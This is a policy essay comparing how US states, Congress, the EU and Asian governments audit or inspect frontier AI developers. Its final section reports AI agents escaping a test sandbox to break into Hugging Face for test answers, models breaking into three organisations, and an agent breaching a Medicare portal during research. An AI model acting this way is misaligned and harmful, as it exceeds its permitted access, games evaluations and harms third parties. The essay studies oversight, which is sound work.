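The American states that regulate frontier AI developers have so far focused on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to write and publish their own safety rules, and allow the state to fine developers that break them. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit.

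### One design in three states

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to resemble SB 53, and both the amended Act and SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists additional thresholds for New York of $100 million in computing costs and 100 victims, but these come from the Act before it was amended.

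Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, so companies can tell whether a law applies to them. But these measures are imperfect signs of danger, because a developer that uses less computing power to reach the same capabilities is exempt.

The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. These laws do not cover the payment company, because it trained no model and its losses would be far too small.

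The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to write a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The law does not prescribe an approach to any topic, so each developer can choose its own thresholds.

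The developer must also publish a transparency report each time it releases a new model to third parties. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments and of any part that outside evaluators played. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own staff, it must send Illinois a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months, but it does not have to publish anything about that model.

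Each state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that does not follow its own framework, which makes the framework binding. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though Illinois excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith. Legislators therefore avoid writing technical rules that would soon be out of date, but the developer decides how demanding its rules are. It can also change them. Illinois gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so a developer whose next model will exceed one of its thresholds could raise the threshold first.

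### What California dropped after a veto

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill from the same sponsor. It kept the computing threshold but left out most of the demanding requirements.

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut the model down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. SB 53 contains none of these duties, but it keeps the requirement for a written safety document, protection for whistleblowers and a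 system for reporting incidents.

SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk was the part of the bill most directly about the model itself. To enforce it, a court would have had to decide how dangerous a particular model was, and opponents argued that developers could not foresee everything other people might do with one. Under SB 53, a court can compare what the developer did with what it promised in its framework. This is much easier, but it does not show whether the model was safe to release.

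### The Illinois audit

SB 315 revives the yearly audit. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Cooley gives the date as 1 January 2028. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The Act sets no later start date for the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The framework and the audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028, but a company that becomes "large" after that has 90 days to comply. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first audit reports may not appear until 2029.

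**Who may audit.** Illinois does not license auditors. The developer picks one with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and can choose a different one next year. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells consulting services to the developer could also audit it.

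There may also be few suitable firms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. The Act does not specify who decides what is necessary. It also mentions only "materials", not interviews or tests of the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate. If the developer refuses, the auditor can disclose this in the report, which must describe the information reviewed.

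Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access to the report, the Act still allows the developer to redact trade secrets and security information. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. But officials would normally have to decide whether to sue before reading it. Brundage and colleagues' proposal is stronger because it would give some regulators the full report.

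### Does the audit test safety?

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The Act does not define substantial compliance, so the auditor must decide how many lapses a developer can have and still meet that standard.

The statute limits the audit to compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports, audits and false statements, although several law firms write that it covers the whole Act. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could find substantial compliance without checking whether the developer had reported every incident. The auditor would still examine incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

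Suppose one developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons at four stages of training, and to stop if a model scores above 20%. It skips one of the four tests on one model. A second developer promises to test "when appropriate" and to respond "proportionately", and tests once. The auditor may have to report a deviation by the first developer and none by the second, although the first was more careful. In this example the auditor learns mainly whether each company kept its own promises, although Kalkar and colleagues classify the Illinois audit as a check on the model.

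Two parts of the audit could reveal more than whether the required documents exist and match, although a cautious auditor might check only that. The assessment of internal controls must cover whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework, so it could show that managers routinely overrule the safety team. The audit also covers the ban on misleading statements. To check compliance with the ban properly, an auditor would have to compare the developer's public claims about catastrophic risk with its internal evidence, as METR did at Anthropic.

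New York may adopt a better version. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would also have a verifier check each year whether a large developer follows its framework, but it would require the verifier to identify where the framework is too vague to assess, judge whether the developer's redactions are justified, and list any public statements that conflict with the findings. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work, and officials could read the full report on request. The second developer in the example would then receive a report stating that "when appropriate" was too vague to assess. The bill still would not let the verifier declare a clear but reckless framework inadequate.

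### Verifiers that no company has to use

Other states are setting up ways to recognise verifiers before requiring anyone to hire them. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official designation as independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues report that applicants must demonstrate their expertise, independence and documented methods to the state's Government Operations Agency, and that organisations will need the designation by 2028 to act in this role. Developers do not have to obtain verification. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The register helps customers find auditors and check their credentials, but it does not require anyone to hire one.

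A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 set up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against state risk standards. Assessment is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a lawsuit against it.

The value of this benefit depends on how often a company expects to be sued. Suppose verification costs $100,000 a year, and a favourable finding would cut the chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit from 50% to 30%. A company that expects one such lawsuit every year would save an average of $1 million a year. A company with a 2% yearly chance of one would save $20,000, so it has no financial reason to take part. Companies that expect to fail may also stay away, just as New York City employers with bad audit results may have kept those results private. A court would also need to check that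 the finding covered the version and use of the AI system that caused the harm.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verifiers would be feasible, what it would cost, and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether the state could license verifiers. The study covers personal injury and property damage of any size, so its scope is much wider than that of the frontier laws.

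The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. A different body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, recommended AI regulation in October. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reports that the state legislator Cliff Hayes expects Virginia to regulate AI in 2027.

Ohio's proposal, HB 628, would give verifiers the most discretion. Under the bill, introduced in December 2025, the attorney general would license verifiers that are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for whichever risks they choose to assess. Two licensed verifiers might therefore approve the same product after examining different risks, and a buyer would have to read both reports to learn what each had examined. The state could withdraw a licence if a verifier's methods became obsolete.

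### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It proposed that verifiers licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, audit frontier models every six months. The verifiers would have been immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Immunity might encourage qualified firms to enter a risky business, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work.

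The 269-page draft would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats objected (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

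On 23 July, the sponsors responded by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would place the heaviest duties on "very large" frontier developers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a licensed verifier would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer that fully complied with a weak framework could therefore pass the Illinois audit but fail this assessment.

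The FRONTIER Act's question is also much harder to answer, because somebody has to define an acceptable level and find a way to measure it. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop the missing standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law. The blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist, so Congress could not bring all the duties into force at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

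Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that the government should do the checking itself at first, because a private market in independent assurance does not yet exist. The government could then gradually hand the work over to approved firms. Starting this way would avoid licensing verifiers before anyone knows what competent work looks like, but the government would have to compete with AI companies for the few experts available.

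According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act under a similar condition, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state laws use nearly the same figures for a different purpose, to decide which risks a developer must write about.

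A high threshold for suspending a model protects developers from officials who might act on weak evidence or for political reasons. But proof that a disaster is imminent may come too late to prevent it, particularly if the danger is a hidden objective that tests cannot detect. A government could require more tests or tighter safeguards when the evidence is weaker, and suspend a model only when danger is imminent.

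In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law by the autumn. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

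The table sorts the state and federal measures by what they make someone check.

| What someone must check | Law or proposal | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|
| A document | SB 53 and the RAISE Act (enacted) | The developer publishes its framework and reports; the attorney general may investigate whether it follows them, but no outsider has to |
| A process | SB 315 (enacted) | An auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and assesses its internal controls |
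| A process | New York's verification bill (proposed) | A verifier does similar work and identifies vague promises |
| A property of the system | Connecticut's pilot (enacted, voluntary) | An approved verifier compares a system's risks with state standards |
| A property of the system | Great American AI Act (draft) | A licensed verifier assesses frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| A property of the system, and the process behind it | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A licensed verifier judges whether safeguards and governance reduce catastrophic risk enough |
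| A property of the system | Anthropic's draft | An evaluation has to find an imminent catastrophic risk before the government acts |
| Only the verifier | SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted); Ohio's HB 628 (proposed) | The state designates, registers or licenses verifiers |
| Nothing yet | Virginia's study (enacted) | A commission considers whether verifiers would be useful |

### One federal law or several state laws

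Federal pre-emption means that a law passed by Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state law more narrowly than the earlier draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that the Act would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children, regulate companies that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the Act would displace.

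Supporters argue that a model sold nationwide should have one set of rules. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" instead of differing state requirements. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and it opposed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it wanted the federal government to set such rules.

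The state laws are so far quite similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds the same basic measures in foreign laws too. A developer that complies in California therefore has little more to do elsewhere, apart from the Illinois audit. The argument for a single law would be stronger if New York passed its own verification bill, because a developer might then need two audits a year under different rules.

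Opponents of pre-emption fear that it would remove working laws and put nothing reliable in their place. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties its override of state laws to the new federal duties. Technology companies' trade groups have often challenged disclosure laws as violations of free speech. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules on those grounds, the ban on state rules could remain, leaving no government able to require the reports. According to the commentary, one more sentence in the bill would solve this.

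Narrowing the broad draft won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, now supports the FRONTIER Act, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases. The bill also leaves states a role in enforcement by letting a state attorney general choose to receive developers' reports and seek penalties under the federal law.

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law's duties are substantially equivalent and include independent audits at least as strict. The FRONTIER Act would require more frequent audits and would require auditors to answer a harder question, but it would cover only "very large" developers, while Illinois covers every large one. Congress could set a similar condition by overriding a state's rules only for developers that are subject to an equivalent federal duty in force.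 Developers would then follow one set of rules, and if a court ruled against the federal law, the state laws would apply again.

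## Regulators with powers of inspection in Europe and Asia

Under the American state laws, regulators mostly read what developers send them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets regulators demand access to the AI itself. It has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, and for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. Paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so those rules do not cover the payment company's agent. The model inside the agent may still have to meet the rules for general-purpose models.

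### A hiring tool on the high-risk route

Before selling software that ranks job applicants, a European company must identify the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the software against thresholds set in advance. The EU's AI Act does not set these thresholds, so one company might require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 between women and men while another accepts 0.6. Technical standards could narrow this choice, but the European bodies that write them are behind schedule.

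The company then compiles a technical file describing the design, training data, test results and arrangements for human oversight. The people who oversee the tool must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act does not specify how faithful an explanation must be or how to check this. A display that highlights words in an applicant's CV might satisfy the rule even if those words had little effect on the ranking.

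The company then carries out a conformity assessment to show that its product meets the legal requirements. For a hiring tool, the company does this itself. It reviews its own file and quality controls, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to read the file first. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside assessor. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require one.

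After the sale, the company must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents. National authorities can demand the file and the training data, and can obtain the source code if other checks prove insufficient. They can therefore check a property of the tool, such as its impact ratio, but usually only once employers are using it. Public bodies that use such tools must also assess the effect on people's rights and send the results to the authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission, the EU's executive, has published a draft template for this assessment.

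A substantial change to the tool requires a new conformity assessment, but if the tool keeps learning after the sale, changes that the company planned and described in the original file do not count as substantial. A tool that retrains itself every month on new applications could therefore keep its old assessment. This is reasonable if the file sets narrow limits on what retraining may change, but a company that assesses itself also chooses those limits.

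### Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028

None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet. The European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that the standards were late and that many countries had not set up their authorities, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how.

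Tools already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and selling a single unit in time exempts every later unit of the same type. A company that sells one copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027 could keep selling that version to private employers without ever assessing it. This gives companies a reason to rush a product out and then leave the design alone, even when a redesign would make it safer. The exemption may not last long, because most software companies have to update their products to keep their customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

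If the hiring tool's maker builds it on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission's AI Office supervises the model. A fault that arises from the combination could then go unaddressed by either regulator. If one company makes both the tool and the model, the AI Office usually supervises both.

The AI Office can also carry out inspections for the AI systems it supervises. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can enter only premises inside the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their work elsewhere, so for those developers the Office will depend more on remote inspection and access to the models.

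### Duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

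Article 55 does not specify how low the risk has to be. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds detail but leaves developers to define what level of risk is acceptable. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model, and have qualified, independent outsiders test the model for systemic risks before release.

The code lets a developer skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception could matter a great deal because so few qualified evaluators exist. The developer also chooses its own evaluators, as in Illinois.

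Checking is supposed to continue after release. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They must update the report when something undermines their reasons for considering the model safe, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. Ongoing checks suit a frequently changing product much better than a single assessment before sale.

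The code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to be meeting the same requirements in another way, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's law firm represents such developers before the Office.

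### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) sets out the main steps in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model or have experts do so, and order the developer to comply or reduce a risk. It can also impose fines and restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Before ordering changes, it normally holds talks with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

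*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it for an evaluation. This access can equal or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off logging, because a developer that could record the test questions might train its next model to pass them.

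The regulation also addresses some conflicts of interest among private auditors. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts between the expert and AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

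These rules narrow the audit gap that Seth and Sankarapu found in Article 55. The Commission's experts now have a legal way to get the access they would need, which METR lacked at Anthropic. However, access alone cannot rule out a hidden objective.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with outside safety recommendations. These are good questions because the answers are specific enough for an inspector to check. For example, an evaluator could confirm that it had the access a developer described.

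More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Informal contact can produce answers faster, but it gives the public less evidence that the Commission has asked the hardest questions.

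By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to its Mythos model before the new powers took effect, so this testing does not show that the EU can force a developer to give access to its model.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, mostly about that year's safety incidents. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A spokesperson said that by early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

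So far, the Commission has mainly used its power to collect files. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its stronger powers where necessary.

### Too few inspectors

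Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the unit responsible for this work at 36. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure of over 40 for the safety unit, out of more than 140 people in the AI Office (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office.

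METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff, so 36 people who did nothing else could run about fourteen such studies at once. That would be enough to cover the few frontier companies, but METR was answering one main question about one company. The 36 also have to read developers' reports, follow up incidents and deal with new models every few months. The amended Act entitles the AI Office to adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget negotiations.

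National authorities are further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing showing that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025. Naming an office is much easier than recruiting people who can test a hiring tool. The delay to December 2027 gives the other countries time to catch up, but in the meantime more tools will come under the exemption for older products.

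### China tests what a model says

China's regulator can block the release of a chatbot until it passes a test. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it releases a service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 services.

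A technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), explains how to do the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. To discourage blanket refusals, it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials also question the models directly.

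This assessment tests the system itself before release, which is more than the EU requires for most high-risk tools, but it mainly tests the content of the model's answers. A 90% pass mark may work for answers to provocative questions, but it would be useless for the payment company's rule, since an agent could break the $500 limit in one test out of ten and still pass. The Measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an agent that only pays its owner's invoices. After an important update, the company has to organise a new assessment itself.

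China's Cyberspace Administration has also enforced its rules on a large scale. In June 2025 it announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign, which included a search for services that had not made the required filing. This shows that the regulator can find and remove products, but it is not clear from the total how many were dangerous.

### South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam

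South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and medical care. A company decides whether its own product qualifies and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If the product qualifies, the company must plan how to manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The Act encourages outside certification but does not require it, so a company can sell a hiring tool that no one else has tested.

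Developers that train very capable models using at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life and send the results to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials into the company's premises and order the company to correct the problem. These powers would let it check more than the results companies submit, but for at least the first year it has promised not to impose fines and to investigate only in exceptional cases. This gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also means the public will have little evidence before 2027 of whether the ministry can enforce them.

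Singapore's AI Verify is a free toolkit and questionnaire that companies run on their own systems, and it has no inspectors. The maker of a hiring tool could use it to measure whether the tool treats men and women equally, but the government sets no pass mark, and the company does not have to publish the result or repeat the test after an update.

Singapore has also tried using outside testers. In a 2025 pilot, the foundation that runs AI Verify paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested whole applications in their actual settings instead of models alone, so they could find faults caused by how an organisation connects a model to its data and tools. The pilot relied on volunteers, who are probably more careful than the average company.

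Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, resembles the European rules for high-risk uses. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone uses it and another after a significant change. The prime minister decides which systems need a certificate from an outside body, and companies can assess the rest themselves. How much outside checking takes place will depend on how many systems the prime minister lists and on whether Vietnam has enough competent assessors. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance, so most of the evidence about enforcement is still to come.

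The table compares what each regime checks.

| Regime | Property or file? | Who checks | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Mostly a file before sale; authorities can test later | Usually the provider | New assessment after a substantial change |
| EU, models with systemic risk | A file, but the Commission can test the model | The developer, outside evaluators under the code, and the Commission | Updated reports under the code; the Commission can evaluate again |
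| China | Sampled answers, along with a file | The company, then the regulator | The company repeats its own assessment |
| South Korea | A file; officials can inspect on suspicion | The company | The company keeps managing the risks |
| Singapore | Measurable properties and a questionnaire | The company or a tester it hires | Nothing compulsory |
| Vietnam | Conformity with legal requirements | An outside body for systems on a list; otherwise the company can do it | New assessment after a significant change |

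None of these regimes routinely checks whether a system's safeguards would stop a forbidden action. The European Commission has the clearest legal power to check this for the most capable models. For example, it could ask a team to attack the developer's own monitoring, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' agreement. For the payment agent, the company's customers and auditors would still have to ask for that test.

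### International promises without inspectors

A developer can move its work to another country, so governments have also tried to agree on common rules. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

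The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer could decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model without clearly breaking the promise. The Call also creates no body to verify what signatories do, so other governments would have to rely on the company's own account or on their domestic regulators. Shared alerts could still be useful, because a warning about a new kind of attack helps the recipients even if nobody can punish the sender.

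Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). No UN body can provide that oversight yet. The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI assess published evidence but have no right to inspect a company or a data centre.

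Uuk reports that the EU is pressing for global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that the signatories of the open letter want the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. Either the board or the UN framework could eventually include a verification body. Governments would first have to agree on which facts it could check and whether its inspectors could enter a data centre over the host country's objections.

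## What happens after a safety rule is broken

Suppose the payment company's agent sends $600 to a supplier without approval. The payment appears on the bank statement, the finance director suspends the agent the same morning, and the bank may be able to get the money back. The company is the victim, investigates the incident and can order the repair. When a frontier developer's agent breaks into someone else's computers, these roles belong to different organisations, often in different countries, and each may have to wait for another to pass on what it knows. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long that can take.

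### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The models were being tested on their maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced their safeguards for the test and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models broke in to get the answers to the test.

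Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it did too. Because Hugging Face had its own evidence, OpenAI would have found it hard to conceal the incident. European officials had no evidence of their own. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

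OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that a contractor had mistakenly given one of its testing environments internet access, and that its models had used the connection to break into three other organisations. Freedman and Hadfield stress that nobody detected the break-ins for months, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Both have long promoted the remedy they recommend, independent verification organisations, but the companies' own accounts support what they say about detection and disclosure.

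### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked another internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September,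 but the prime minister's office heard of the incident only nine days after the email arrived.

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's recording the breach and reporting it. In late July, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice about the Hugging Face case, unaware that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

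OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September. OpenAI had recorded the breach by then, but Marles says Altman did not mention it.

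The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed how OpenAI and the Australian government had acted. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

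The consequences so far have been mostly political. On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

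### The first test of the EU's rules

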